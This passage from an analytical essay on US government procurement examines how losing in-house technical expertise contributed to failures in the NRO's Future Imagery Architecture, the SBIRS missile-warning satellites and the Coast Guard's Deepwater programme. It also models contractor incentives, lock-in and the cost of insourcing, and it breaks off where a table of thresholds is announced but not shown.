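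Congress was cutting government staff and funding for the research centres and other support contractors. Druyun, a leading advocate of the reforms, warned that if Congress kept cutting all three, the Air Force "will not have sufficient resources to effectively manage its acquisition programs". She gave this warning in the same year that the NRO chose a contractor for FIA.

### Future Imagery Architecture

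Lockheed had built the NRO's photographic satellites since the 1970s. FIA was supposed to replace them with smaller, lighter ones that could fly on smaller rockets. Boeing won the contract in 1999, in what The Space Review calls "a stunning upset".

Boeing's price was very low. A team under Martin Faga, which reviewed the programme in 2002, heard that both bidders had treated the contract as a must-win, because the loser would have no experts left by the next competition. The NRO's own initial estimate was realistic and fitted under a cost cap set by Congress. But budgets were shrinking, the intelligence agencies wanted more, and Boeing's price made it look as though there was money to spare, so officials added work without adding funds. They also signed the contract before the agencies had agreed on all the requirements. Changes outside the programme's original scope used up $900 million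 of the $1 billion initially reserved for unexpected problems.

The NRO then tied almost all of Boeing's fee to how closely the final cost matched the bid. As a simplified example, suppose a satellite will really cost $5 billion but the firm has bid $4 billion, and its fee shrinks with every dollar above the bid until nothing is left at $4.6 billion, a 15 percent overrun. The firm loses its whole fee if it reports the true cost early, but it can hope to keep some of it by sticking to its estimate. It can also make the estimate look better for a while by spending less on testing and risk reduction. According to the NRO, Boeing held to its first estimate long after it had become impossible, and spent little of its reserve in the early stages. By 2002 the overrun had passed 15 percent, so the NRO had no fee left to reward Boeing for keeping to the schedule, which by then mattered most.

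A strong government team might have noticed this from the engineering. After a Senate audit, the NRO told the committee that the first FIA team had relied on contractors and lacked the expertise to spot technical problems or the risks in some of the new requirements. The auditors found that expertise among the NRO's military and civilian staff had declined considerably over the previous 10 to 20 years.

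By May 2002 parts of the design looked unworkable, but Boeing was still sending reassuring reports, according to Physics Today's *Death of a spy satellite program* (2007), which summarises a New York Times investigation. A review panel expected the programme to exceed its $5 billion budget by $2 billion to $3 billion but still advised the government to continue. The NRO renegotiated the contract the next year, adding money for testing and simplifying the fee. In November 2003 it told congressional staff that the budget covered all anticipated needs and that the technical design was solid.

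It was wrong on both counts. By 2005 the government had spent more than $10 billion, including $4 billion to $5 billion in overruns, and the first launch had slipped from 2005 to 2009, according to GlobalSecurity.org's *Future Imagery Architecture*. That April the NRO's acting director, Dennis Fitzgerald, gave Boeing a score of zero for six months' work, largely because it had failed to control the subcontractors who did more than half the work. In July a panel recommended that Boeing stop work on the optical satellites, which take ordinary photographs and made up most of the programme. The government cancelled them in September and turned to Lockheed Martin, but Boeing kept the radar-imaging satellites.

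The NRO and its partner, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, had already told Congress, in the response that Olsen forwarded, that they had gone too far in reducing oversight and that TSPR does not "reduce the need for a full and trained government program team". They also admitted that they had adopted commercial practices and insight partly to help justify accepting the lower price. This admission is more damaging than what they said about TSPR, because it means that officials used the reform as a reason to believe a price they had grounds to doubt.

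### Rival explanations

Some observers blame the requirements. In *FIA Autopsy*, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2007) writes that if he had to choose one cause, he would pick requirements that were unrealistic for the money, technology and expertise available. He also thought there had been so many engineering and management disasters that FIA would probably have failed anyway. He quotes Heather Wilson, a Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, whose rule for such projects was to "aim for only one miracle per program". This explanation is consistent with a loss of expertise, since an agency asks for several breakthroughs at once when nobody with enough authority can tell which requirements depend on one.

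The cost cap is harder to assess because the reviewers disagreed about it. Faga's team blamed too little money in the early years, when engineers do most of the work to reduce risk, and told congressional staff that the cap was not the issue. A panel under Wanda Austin of the Aerospace Corporation concluded in 2004 that the mere existence of a cap had changed how managers behaved. A Senate staff member objected that Congress had always been open to requests for more money. The panel and the staff member may both be right, since a manager who knows about a cap may not ask for more.

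Boeing's inexperience clearly mattered, as it had built communications satellites and rockets but few large optical systems. The Lexington Institute's *Spy Satellites*, a commentary from a defence think tank, notes that the existing contractor had lost eleven of the last twelve competitions for military space systems. Newcomers find it easier to be optimistic because they have not yet run into the problems. The commentary calls the Pentagon "a naive customer" that turned down a conservative but feasible bid for a more radical one. If that is right, the NRO failed at the second of Kettl's questions, whom to buy from, as well as the first. But better requirements cannot prevent some of the failures of an inexperienced firm. Poor workmanship shut down Boeing's battery and power-electronics plants for a time, and trouble at a chip factory delayed parts that both the design and the schedule relied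 on.

The radar satellites are the best evidence against blaming TSPR alone. Boeing had won them under the same contract, from the same agency and with the same thin government team. Bruce Carlson, a later director of the NRO, said that the company was "performing remarkably well" on them, according to the Lexington Institute's *NRO Lauds Boeing Performance On Radar Spysat*. By February 2016 four were in orbit. But the comparison is imperfect, because the radar satellites were less complex and the NRO had by then rewritten the contract and moved back toward its old style of oversight.

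It is also unclear whether more expertise would have helped much, since the NRO began with a realistic estimate and set it aside. Bob Mikelskas, a member of Austin's panel, had interviewed the officials who chose Boeing and said that they wanted to believe acquisition reform would work. The panel found that these officials had underestimated the risk in testing and assembling the satellites, partly because they trusted commercial practices. The officials who judged the technical risks also failed to communicate them properly to the colleagues who estimated costs, so the NRO did not make full use of the knowledge it had. The evidence suggests that weak expertise made it easier to accept an attractive price and harder to notice the consequences, but that budget pressure and wishful thinking also played a large part.

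### The Young panel

FIA was one of several troubled space programmes, and in 2002 the Pentagon asked a panel led by A. Thomas Young, a former NASA centre director and aerospace executive, to look for common causes. The Young panel's report, *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (Defense Science Board/Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, 2003), described the FIA programme then under contract as underfunded, technically flawed and "not executable". The panel thought more money and a new schedule could rescue it.

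The panel's most useful contribution was to explain how a reasonable-looking budget goes wrong. Cost estimators express uncertainty as odds, so an "80/20" budget has an 80 percent chance of being enough and a "50/50" budget has an even chance. The NRO and the Air Force budgeted at 50/50, assuming that bad luck in one area would be balanced by good luck in another. This rarely happens in space programmes, because a small fault can ruin a whole satellite and the savings from good luck are seldom as large as the losses from bad luck. The panel thought competitive bids were usually closer to 20/80, with only a 20 percent chance of being enough. It gave the example of a programme with an 80/20 cost of $5 billion.

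| Basis for the budget | Chance that it is enough | Budget | Growth needed to reach $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 estimate | 80% | $5.00 billion | none |
| 50/50 estimate | 50% | $3.75 billion | 33% |
| Typical winning bid | 20% | $2.50 billion | 100% |

An agency that budgets from the winning bid can therefore see its costs double even if the engineers make no unusual mistakes. The panel found that for most programmes, cost growth of 50 to 100 percent was already predictable when the government signed the contract. It recommended 80/20 budgets that included a reserve of 20 to 25 percent. It also wanted officials to lower a bidder's technical score for pricing any part of the work far too low, since a firm that underprices a job probably does not understand it. Both remedies require government estimators who know what the job should cost.

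The panel thought the government's ability to manage space programmes had "seriously eroded", partly because TSPR had sidelined programme managers and nearly eliminated the government's own systems engineering, the work of making the parts of a design fit together and meet the need. At the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center, authorised posts for engineering and management officers fell from 1,428 in 1992 to 856 in 2003. As at NASA, the loss of experience was greater than the headcount suggests. Over the same years, posts for lieutenants, the most junior officers, rose from 76 to 315, or from about 5 percent of the total to 37 percent. The centre had also lost 62 percent of its colonels and lieutenant colonels. A typical programme manager stayed for about two years, too short to see how an early decision turned out.

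Many of the panel's members came from the industry it was judging. Young had retired from Lockheed Martin, which lost the FIA competition, and the president of the Aerospace Corporation was also a member. Both organisations stood to gain from the panel's advice, which was to hold fewer competitions against existing contractors and make full use of research centres like Aerospace. However, the staffing figures came from the government, and the panel also criticised industry, finding cases where firms knew about serious problems and did not tell senior officials.

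The panel returned a year later. Jablonski's *Report shows space programs improving*, the Air Force's account of the findings, stressed that a change of culture was under way. Trade press coverage of the same review was less favorable. FlightGlobal's *Task force slams inefficient budgeting, poor decisions and lack of co-ordination* reported some progress but also continuing trouble with budgets and requirements.

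### The missile-warning satellites

The Young panel said the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) could be a "case study for how not to execute a space program". SBIRS satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and the Air Force began the programme in 1996 to replace an older system. The prime contractor was Lockheed Martin, which lost the FIA competition to Boeing but ran into similar trouble on SBIRS under the same approach. Boeing's inexperience therefore cannot fully explain the trouble in both programmes.

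SBIRS had 18 key performance parameters, but the panel thought more than four or five would leave a manager too little room for trade-offs. The Air Force had also handed the job of managing requirements to the contractor. The panel regarded that job as an inherently governmental function, which in US law means work so closely tied to the public interest that only government employees may do it.

The programme went through 94 requirements changes before the Air Force restructured it in August 2002, and GAO blamed them for some of the early overruns and delays. The top-level requirements had stayed the same, but the contractor had needed clarifications and refinements to understand some of them. Air Force officials attributed most of the earlier changes to weak management under TSPR. Nobody had defined the lower-level requirements well or ranked them, and people in the programme asked the contractor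 for work without going through the proper process. The contractor therefore got the information missing from the performance targets late and piecemeal, and nobody added up the cost.

The programme also passed its critical design review in 2001 with only half of its design drawings finished, although GAO considers 90 percent good practice. The first sensor then turned out to give off electromagnetic noise that could have disturbed the satellite carrying it. Engineers made 39 changes to reduce the noise, which delayed delivery by at least ten months. The government could have used the review to say that the design was not ready. GAO does not say why officials approved it, and pressure to keep to the schedule could explain the decision just as well as a lack of expertise.

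Some of the damage had other causes. In 1998 the Air Force delayed the main satellites by two years to pay for other things, and the programme office and the contractor spent 25 of the contract's first 60 months replanning.

The 2002 restructuring removed TSPR from the contract and returned more oversight to the government. By then the value of the development contract had risen from an original $1.8 billion, according to GAO, to $4.4 billion. Costs kept rising afterwards, partly because the hardware still reflected the early design decisions. GAO's *Space Acquisitions* later put the estimate for the whole programme at $12.2 billion in 2009 prices, nearly three times the initial $4.4 billion, for one satellite fewer. By 2011 GAO was reporting progress and expected SBIRS to bring significant advances in capability. As with the FIA radar satellites, a programme that began badly under TSPR could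 still produce something useful once the government took a larger part in it.

### Owning the technical baseline

Air Force officials later called what they had lost "owning the technical baseline". The National Academies workshop defined the technical baseline as the data and knowledge a programme office needs to set, trade off, check, change and accept a system's design, cost, schedule and performance. An office owns it when its people know enough to make informed, timely and independent decisions about these things.

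Claude Bolton, a former Air Force acquisition official, told the workshop that owning the baseline means having ready access to the contractor's data and being smart enough to understand them. The government does not have to buy all the data to do this. Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, set a higher standard. He thought the government should know which trade-offs the designers had made, what the alternatives were and why the designers had rejected them, and should agree with the choice. With FIA's lower orbit, an office that met Bolton's standard could have worked out how much coverage the satellite would lose. To meet Griffin's, it would also have had to know the other ways to get the same benefit and to have decided that the lower orbit was best.

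The workshop accepted that people outside government could hold some of this knowledge. Its "government team" could include research centres and independent contractors, but not the prime contractor whose work the team was judging. Not everyone there rejected TSPR. Gary Kyle, a former Air Force contracting executive, said it could work if the contract defined insight properly and so kept the government team engaged.

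Jon Ogg, a former chief engineer at Air Force Materiel Command, thought a later reorganisation had made the loss of engineers worse. Until the mid-2000s, senior engineers at each of the command's three acquisition centres could move staff between programmes to broaden their experience. The Air Force then placed engineers under individual programme managers, who could reassign them without consulting the engineering office, and in Ogg's view such moves stalled. Engineers who have worked on several satellites can check what a contractor says is normal against what they saw on other programmes.

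These were the opinions of workshop participants, many of whom had spent their careers in government engineering, and the workshop did not test them against programme results. Colonel Robert Strasser, who managed the B-2 bomber programme, said that over two decades the Air Force had gone "from oversight, to insight, to out-of-sight". He also argued that the government should keep its own knowledge of a system that will be in service for decades, because the contractor's experts retire, die or move to other programmes, and some refuse to relocate when the firm moves its plant. Boeing's Crater engineers had refused such a move before Columbia's last flight.

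## Judging what was delivered: the US Coast Guard's Deepwater programme

A buyer that has asked for the right thing can still fail to notice when it receives something else. It checks for this at acceptance, the last of a contract's four stages, and usually finds it harder to complain once it has accepted the product. Nobody can test everything on a ship, so somebody has to know which tests matter and recognise results that look wrong. An official who finds a fault must also be willing to refuse delivery, even when crews are waiting for the ship and the agency has promised Congress a date. An agency that writes good specifications may still have nobody with the skill or authority to judge and refuse what it is sent.

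The US Coast Guard ran into all of these difficulties with Deepwater, the largest purchase in its history. It began the programme in the late 1990s to replace or modernise its ships, aircraft and communications.

### Why the Coast Guard hired an integrator

The Coast Guard had more than 90 cutters and 200 aircraft for missions over 50 miles from shore, and many were wearing out. It decided to buy a whole new fleet, with the communications to link it, as a single package rather than replace one class at a time. Three industry teams competed, and in June 2002 the Coast Guard gave the contract to Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a company that Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman owned jointly. The Coast Guard expected to spend $17 billion over 30 years.

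The company was a lead systems integrator, so unlike an ordinary prime contractor, it also worked out what the government should buy. The Coast Guard described its needs broadly, such as the ability to intercept illegal migrants at sea. The company chose the mix of ships and aircraft and wrote the specifications for each. Coast Guard officials told auditors that they had bought the proposal as a package and could not reject any single part of it, according to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2008).

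The Coast Guard hired an integrator partly because it lacked the expertise to manage so large a purchase itself, though supervising an integrator takes much of the same expertise. The approach was also politically attractive. Public management scholars Trevor Brown and David Van Slyke, who studied Deepwater with Matthew Potoski, say in The Business of Government's *Federal Acquisition and Complex Contracting* that its novelty helped the Coast Guard win authorisation and money from Congress.

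### The contractor's part in judging its own work

More than 30 joint teams of Coast Guard and company staff ran the programme day to day. The company led the teams that handled individual ships and aircraft, and Coast Guard members served on them as "customer" representatives. The company also drafted the orders that set out its own tasks and was the main author of the test plans. Coast Guard project managers tracked this work but could not direct it as much as they wanted, because the contract gave the company final responsibility for results.

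The Coast Guard's engineers had only an advisory role. While the company was designing the National Security Cutter, the largest of the new ships, the engineers warned that it might not last as long as the Coast Guard needed and recommended changes. Officials told GAO that these warnings were ignored. As with the foam strike on Columbia, government employees saw the problem but had no power to act on it.

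The programme also had too few staff. It said it needed 264 in fiscal year 2004, received money for 224 and had 209 in post, according to GAO's *Contract Management* (2004). Fifteen people served on three or more teams at once. Military officers moved to other jobs every three or four years, and the Coast Guard did not fund a post that would have let their replacements train beside them.

Little of the available knowledge reached the people who decided the company's first annual bonus. Technical specialists were supposed to rate the company on five factors, including quality and innovation, but the Coast Guard had not defined any of them in a measurable way. The specialist who monitored the ships sent in comments that were never included in the calculation, and learned this only from GAO's auditors. Another used words such as "good", which a board member turned into numbers without telling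 the specialist. The specialists' scores came to 82.5 percent, the board recommended 90, and the head of the programme settled on 87. The company received $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million, after a year in which the Coast Guard's own reports had recorded problems with schedule, cost and performance.

Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman were also the two main subcontractors, and they alone decided whether to make an item themselves or hold a competition for it. Their guidance encouraged competition but did not require it. GAO found that the Coast Guard had not measured how much competition took place, so it could not readily tell whether it was paying a fair price.

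### The lengthened patrol boats

The first ships the programme delivered were old ones it had altered. The Coast Guard planned to lengthen all 49 of its 110-foot patrol boats to 123 feet to keep them useful until a new class was ready. Bollinger Shipyards of Louisiana, which had built the boats, did the work as a subcontractor.

A longer hull bends more as waves lift it, so the contract set a minimum section modulus, which measures how well a hull resists bending. Engineers calculate it from the shape and thickness of the hull's cross-section. The minimum was 3,113 cubic inches, and Bollinger gave the Coast Guard a figure of 5,232.

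Bollinger delivered the first boat, the *Matagorda*, in March 2004, and its hull buckled that September. New calculations put the section modulus at 2,615, which was 16 percent below the minimum and half of what Bollinger had reported, according to Professional Mariner's *Feds renew lawsuit against Bollinger in cutter cracked-hull case*. By then the Coast Guard had four boats. It asked for stronger hulls on the next four and took delivery of them too, but the changes did not work. On 30 November 2006 it withdrew all eight from service, and in May 2007 revoked its acceptance of them.

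A naval architect with the drawings could have recalculated the section modulus before the *Matagorda* went to sea. The Coast Guard did question the 5,232 figure. According to the government's complaint, as reported by the trade magazine *WorkBoat*, Bollinger said it would have the American Bureau of Shipping, an independent body that sets standards for ships, review the calculation, but it never did. Somebody at the Coast Guard therefore knew enough to be suspicious, and the failure came later, when the Coast Guard accepted the boat without seeing the review.

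The government also alleged that Bollinger had run the calculation three times and submitted only the highest result. A trial judge dismissed the suit because the government had not shown that Bollinger knew its figures were false, but an appeals court revived it. Bollinger settled in 2015, and no court decided whether it was liable (U.S. Department of Justice, *Bollinger Shipyards Agrees to Settle False Claims Act Suit*).

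The boats' electronics had separate faults. Michael DeKort, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, raised them inside the company in 2003, according to a letter from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group (POGO (2008) names DeKort as the lead engineer early in the programme). After a complaint to a government hotline in 2006, investigators confirmed two of the four concerns in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007). (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, which the Coast Guard joined in 2003.)

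One concerned cables. The contract required all new cables to give off little smoke in a fire, but about 85 on each boat did not meet this requirement. The company asked for an exemption in May 2004 and installed the substitutes on at least four boats before it got one. The Coast Guard approved the request that December without having found out how flammable or toxic the substitutes were.

The other concerned equipment on deck, which the company certified would withstand extreme weather. But 30 components on each boat either fell short of the standard or had never been tested against it. On the *Matagorda*'s form, the company wrote that no weather requirement applied, although the same form cited the military standard that set one. The DHS Office of Inspector General concluded that anyone at the Coast Guard who had reviewed the form would have noticed this. The Coast Guard told investigators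 that it did not know about the problem until July 2005, when it had already accepted seven boats.

By then the Coast Guard depended on the boats and had no good way to refuse them. The company asked it to waive the weather standard, arguing that the boats would probably never encounter the conditions the standard covered. Enforcing the contract would take boats out of service when the Coast Guard was already short of them, but granting the waiver would send crews to sea with equipment that might fail in a storm.

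The two remaining complaints turned out differently. A Coast Guard inspector had noticed that the shielding on some cables might let classified signals leak, and the Coast Guard decided to accept the risk. Tests over the next two years found no leaks from the cables. The boats' security cameras left gaps in their view, but the contract required only a video surveillance system, not full coverage. The company had met the contract, so even highly skilled inspectors would have had no grounds to complain at acceptance.

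### Ships with nothing to test against

The missing camera requirement was a small example of a wider problem. Under its usual rules, the Coast Guard had to write down what a ship must be able to do before anyone designed it, and testers could later compare the ship with that document. The Coast Guard had exempted Deepwater from these rules. In 2006, officials realised that the National Security Cutter, already under construction, had no such document, and they had to write one. The Coast Guard paid for and received the first cutter without determining whether its planned capabilities would meet the service's needs.

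The Long-Range Interceptor, a small boat for the new cutters, shows how expensive this could be. The company proposed a top speed of 45 knots, which Coast Guard officials later called unrealistic and unnecessary for any of their missions. The specified fuel tank was too small for the promised range, and the electrical system was too weak. By the time the company had fixed these and other faults, the price of the first boat had risen from $744,621 to almost $3 million. The boat was also too heavy for the cutter's launching system, so the Coast Guard had to pay to change the cutter. Officials decided to stop after one boat.

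In 2009 the DHS inspector general found structural and technical problems with the National Security Cutter, even though the builder had met the terms of the contract (Washington Technology, *IG*, 2009). The Coast Guard had to renegotiate part of the contract to correct them. A buyer that lets the contractor write the specification may therefore find at acceptance that a disappointing ship meets the contract.

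### When cutting corners pays

The patrol boats also raise the question of what a weak buyer does to a contractor's incentives. A firm that cuts a corner saves money now and risks a penalty later. Let S be the saving, p the chance that the government catches the fault and makes the firm pay for it, and F the amount the firm then loses. On average, the firm gains from cutting the corner when

S > p × F

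Suppose a shipyard can save $2 million by skipping inspections and using thinner steel, but would lose $10 million if the government caught it.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Average result for the yard | Penalty needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.0 million | loses $3.0 million | $4 million |
| 40% | $4.0 million | loses $2.0 million | $5 million |
| 20% | $2.0 million | breaks even | $10 million |
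| 10% | $1.0 million | gains $1.0 million | $20 million |
| 5% | $0.5 million | gains $1.5 million | $40 million |

In the earlier model of expertise as a stock, an agency that kept a fifth of its work in-house fell from 100 points of expertise to 48 in ten years. Suppose that agency starts with a 40 percent chance of catching the thin steel, and the chance falls in proportion to its expertise. The chance falls below 20 percent during the tenth year, and from then on the yard does better by cheating, even though the contract and the penalty haven't changed. If the agency also offers buyouts in the first three years, the yard reaches that point in the fifth year.

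In principle, the government can make up for weak inspection with heavier penalties. In the Bollinger case it sought $38.6 million in damages, which the law allowed a court to triple to about $116 million. A penalty that large would deter a yard from trying to save $2 million even if the chance of detection were only 2 percent. But Bollinger settled for $8.5 million and gave up some contract claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Louisiana Shipyard Settles ‘False Claims’ Suit for $8.5M* (2015), which puts the Coast Guard's payment for the work at about $78 million. With a penalty of $8.5 million, the chance of detection would have to be almost 24 percent. The settlement also came eleven years after the *Matagorda* buckled. A firm weighing the risk in advance would consider the penalty the government is likely to collect, which depends on proving what the firm knew as well as on finding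 the fault.

Losing future orders can be a larger penalty than a fine, but only if the buyer is willing to use another supplier. In 2008 the Coast Guard chose Bollinger to build the Fast Response Cutter, the replacement for its patrol boats, under a contract worth $88 million with options for another $1.5 billion. POGO's *Protest of Latest Deepwater Contract Confirms Need for Contractor Responsibility Database* objected at the time that the Justice Department was still investigating the lengthened boats. The choice was not obviously bad for the fleet, since Bollinger had delivered twelve of the new cutters by January 2015. But other yards would have learned from it that they could still win contracts after a failed job.

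The arithmetic assumes that a firm will cheat whenever cheating is profitable, but many firms don't. DeKort spent years trying to get a contractor to meet the terms of its contract. Penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes, because a shipyard that believes its figures doesn't expect to be penalised for them. If Bollinger made an honest mistake in its calculation, a heavier fine would have changed little, and the Coast Guard's best protection would have been an engineer who checked it. An agency's expertise is therefore worth more than its effect on cheating alone would suggest.

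### Complex contracting

Brown, Potoski and Van Slyke explain Deepwater through a theory of what they call complex contracting. A purchase is complex if nobody can be sure beforehand what the product will cost or how it will perform, and both sides must make investments that are of little use outside the deal. The uncertainty leaves gaps in the contract, and the investments make it hard for either side to leave when the other exploits those gaps.

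Suppose the Coast Guard has trained its crews on one firm's design and stocked spare parts for it, so that switching would waste $50 million. If a rival would do the next job for $100 million, the present supplier can charge almost $150 million before switching saves the Coast Guard money. The Coast Guard can exploit the supplier too. A firm that has spent $30 million on tools no other customer needs may accept a price that recovers only part of that, because it would recover none of it without the order. Each side can also exploit the other without breaking the contract, for example by charging heavily for a small change or demanding extras that the wording does not quite exclude.

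The three scholars call behaviour "consummate" when it keeps to the cooperative spirit of the deal, and "perfunctory" when a party does only what the contract strictly requires. In their account, Deepwater began with a "honeymoon" in which both sides made sacrifices for the partnership. As the work increased, each side found it harder to tell whether the other was being consummate or perfunctory, and both eventually looked after their own interests. The theory's language of trust can obscure the importance of technical knowledge here. When a firm says that a change will take six months, only someone who understands the work can tell whether the firm is cooperating.

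By March 2004, less than two years into the contract, Coast Guard officials had told GAO that they could not realistically end it without revising their whole strategy, because the company had chosen the assets that made up the programme.

Brown and Van Slyke blame the contract, which did not suit such an uncertain purchase, rather than the use of an integrator. They also blame the way teams started work before anyone had settled who could make decisions or who would pay for them. In the first year, 27 of the 31 teams had no approved charter. They call the idea of banning integrators "foolish", although Congress later limited their use. Their counterexample is Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013. None of its 55 vendors had the job of making the parts work together, and the health department lacked the capacity to do it.

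This is a good argument that somebody has to integrate a complex system, but a weaker one for giving the job to a company whose owners also sell the parts. The disagreement with GAO, which thought the contractor had too much control, is also smaller than it looks. Brown and Van Slyke say that both the Coast Guard and the company had too few skilled contract managers, and that these managers must be "in house". An agency without them would have struggled to write the better rules that the scholars recommend.

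The Army's Future Combat Systems programme used the same model on a larger scale. The Army hired Boeing, working with the technology firm SAIC, as lead systems integrator to equip its brigades with new vehicles, drones and sensors on a single network. GAO said the Army had chosen this approach for reasons similar to the Coast Guard's, and it raised similar concerns about both programmes, including that the government would be less able to oversee them over the long term. The defence secretary cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, before most of it had gone into production. The programme is therefore further evidence that a huge package is difficult to define and manage, but it offers much less evidence than Deepwater about how the government decides whether to accept what contractors deliver.

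Agencies tend to hire integrators for the most difficult projects, so two famous failures do not prove that integrators cause failure. *Lead Systems Integrators* (Loudin, 2010) reviewed past arrangements of this kind across the Defense Department, including TSPR in the Air Force. According to the journal's editor, the data suggested that using an integrator was not, by itself, a good predictor of cost growth. But the editor also noted that these arrangements had led the department to put less emphasis on its own systems engineering. The effects of that change may not appear until a later programme.

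### The Coast Guard takes over

In April 2007 the head of the Coast Guard, Admiral Thad Allen, announced that the service would become its own integrator. He said it had relied too heavily on contractors to do the government's work. Coast Guard officers took over leadership of the joint teams, and project managers became responsible for results. The service gave its engineers authority to approve technical standards and began to buy each kind of ship and aircraft separately, holding competitions where it could.

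The Coast Guard also changed who checked the ships. On the first National Security Cutter, engineers had to certify 987 standards for the hull, machinery and electrical systems, and the company supplied the documents for 892 of them. From the third cutter on, the Coast Guard planned to have the American Bureau of Shipping review about 200 standards. Navy inspectors carried out the first cutter's acceptance trials in April 2008. Both the bureau and the Navy inspectors were independent of the builder.

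The Coast Guard took back the authority to decide some years before it could use it fully, partly because it was short of staff. Almost 20 percent of acquisition posts were vacant in 2008, and support contractors filled some of the gaps. In the aviation programme, every analyst who tracked costs was a contractor. The Coast Guard also lacked a model to work out how many ships of each kind it needed, so it kept planning for numbers very close to those the company had chosen, including 8 National Security Cutters and 25 Offshore Patrol Cutters.

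By then the estimated cost of Deepwater had risen by 42 percent, from $17 billion to $24.2 billion. The programme's troubles account for some of this, but the Coast Guard had also taken on more security work after the attacks of September 2001. Costs kept rising under the government's own management, and by May 2011 the total could have been as high as $29.3 billion, according to GAO's *Case Study 14*. Part of the later increase may have been growth that officials could now see. Under the old arrangement they reported overruns only for the programme as a whole, and only a catastrophic overrun would have crossed the threshold. Once they reported by asset, they found that the National Security Cutters would cost $520 million more than planned.

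The fleet's later record is mixed. The Fast Response Cutter reached service after the Coast Guard dropped an earlier design with a flawed hull. The Offshore Patrol Cutter, which the Coast Guard bought after Deepwater as a separate programme, has had more trouble. The service plans to spend more than $17 billion on 25 of them, as much as it once expected to pay for all of Deepwater, though the figures are not adjusted for inflation. GAO's *Offshore Patrol Cutter* (2025) reports that the programme's cost rose by 41 percent between 2012 and 2022 and that the first ship was running more than five years late. By July 2025 the Coast Guard had stopped construction of the third and fourth ships.

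On paper this programme has most of what Deepwater lacked. The Coast Guard's own design team approves the drawings, the American Bureau of Shipping inspects the ships, government staff work at each yard, and an independent Navy organisation is responsible for the tests. A hurricane caused some of the delay by wrecking much of the first builder's yard in 2018, just as work was about to start. But the Coast Guard also let that builder begin all four ships before the design was stable, which led to rework. GAO had warned about this approach since 2020, yet in August 2024 the second builder also started its first ship without a stable design. Better oversight can show that a design is not ready, but the agency still has to decide to wait, and the Coast Guard badly wanted to replace cutters that were past their planned service lives.

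### Social services

It is harder to judge whether a contractor has helped a family in difficulty than to judge a ship, which can be measured and whose hull will eventually buckle if it is weak. Before turning to Deepwater, Van Slyke studied social service contracts for *The Mythology of Privatization in Contracting for Social Services* (2003), interviewing public and nonprofit managers in New York State, where county governments paid mostly nonprofit organisations to provide these services. The interviews covered whether the counties were buying in a competitive market and whether they had enough management capacity to contract well.

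Van Slyke found little competition and too little management capacity. Governments were cutting management staff while contracting out more, which put their ability to be smart buyers at risk. The counties therefore could not rely on either competition or their own checks.

Interviews in one state cannot show how common this problem is elsewhere, or how much worse the services were as a result, but they do suggest that it does not depend on advanced technology. A county may also find poor work harder to detect than the Coast Guard did. When the *Matagorda*'s hull failed within six months, everyone had to look at the calculation again, but a poor counselling service can send in satisfactory reports for years without a comparable failure that would make an official check them.

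## Taking the work back

A county that finds its counselling contractor has done poor work for years can hire another contractor or return the work to its own employees, which US officials call insourcing. Being able to insource is valuable even if the county never does it, because a contractor that knows the county could do the work itself has a reason to keep prices down and standards up.

Suppose a city hired a firm twelve years ago to run its buses and now wants to run them itself. It needs drivers and mechanics, and managers who know enough to hire good ones. It needs depots, which the firm may own, and data such as each bus's repair history and the passenger counts behind the timetable. If the firm wrote the scheduling software, the city also needs the legal right to use and change it. Unless the original contract granted that right, the city must buy it from the firm, the only possible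 seller. The buses have to keep running during the handover, so for some months the city pays two organisations and needs the firm to cooperate even though it is about to lose the business.

A government that takes work back can buy some of what it needs faster than the rest. A city may be able to rent a depot within weeks, but it can hire an experienced scheduler only if somebody else has been employing schedulers. When the Coast Guard took over Deepwater, it immediately gained the authority to run the programme but was still short of staff a year later.

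### From many bidders to one supplier

The economist Oliver Williamson used the term "fundamental transformation" for the way a buyer that starts with many bidders can end up locked in to one of them. Some work requires assets, such as machines, sites or skills, that lose much of their value in any other use (Williamson 2009, *Transaction Cost Economics*). Bidders compete on roughly equal terms before anyone has invested in these assets. Afterwards only the winner has them, so when the contract comes up for renewal the buyer is in practice bargaining with one firm.

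Suppose ten firms could each run the city's buses for $50 million a year, after spending $15 million to set up. In the first competition, they all have to recover the $15 million. When the five-year contract ends, the winner has already recovered it, but a rival would still have to add $3 million a year to its price. The winner can therefore bid almost $53 million a year and keep the work, although its costs are only $50 million.

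Some of these assets are obvious when the two sides sign the contract, but others develop while the firm does the work. Williamson's example is the skill people gain on the job. If the government has stopped doing the work itself, the supplier's advantage grows over both its rivals and the government.

A buyer can limit the problem by asking for a less specialised product. Williamson points out that such a product usually performs less well. A city that buys standard buses gives up some features it wanted, but many firms can maintain the buses.

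Williamson generally advises buying in the market when the assets are ordinary. When they are specialised and large unforeseen changes are likely, it is often better to have one organisation do everything, because a buyer and a seller who cannot leave each other will fight over who pays for each change. He reports that by 2006 researchers had tested the theory more than 800 times, with broadly supportive results. In *Three Essays on Public Procurement*, Huitink (2017) argues that a government's bargaining power also depends on how many other sellers there are and how much of their income comes from that government, but leaves this argument for others to test.

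Huitink used US federal purchases of information technology to test whether complex purchases attract fewer bids. Firms may avoid a complex project because it is risky, but they may also avoid a simple one because they expect to lose to one of many competitors. The two effects mostly cancelled out. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the number of initial bids how dependent it will later become on its supplier.

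### How large an overcharge is worth tolerating

Leaving a supplier costs money, so a sensible buyer will put up with some overcharging. Suppose an agency could do a job itself for $50 million a year once it had rebuilt the ability. Rebuilding would cost $60 million, made up of $40 million to recruit and train staff, $10 million for workshops, $6 million for data and design rights, and $4 million to run two organisations side by side during the handover. It would take two years, during which the agency would still be paying the contractor.

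Let C be the cost of rebuilding, T the number of years it takes, H the number of years the agency looks ahead, and x the amount the contractor overcharges each year. The agency gains by taking the work back when

x × (H − T) > C

If the agency looks ten years ahead, it has eight years to recover its $60 million, so the threshold is $7.5 million a year. It should tolerate a price of up to $57.5 million for work it could do for $50 million, an overcharge of 15 percent. The table gives the threshold for other horizons. The third column applies a 5 percent discount rate, which gives future savings less weight than money spent now.

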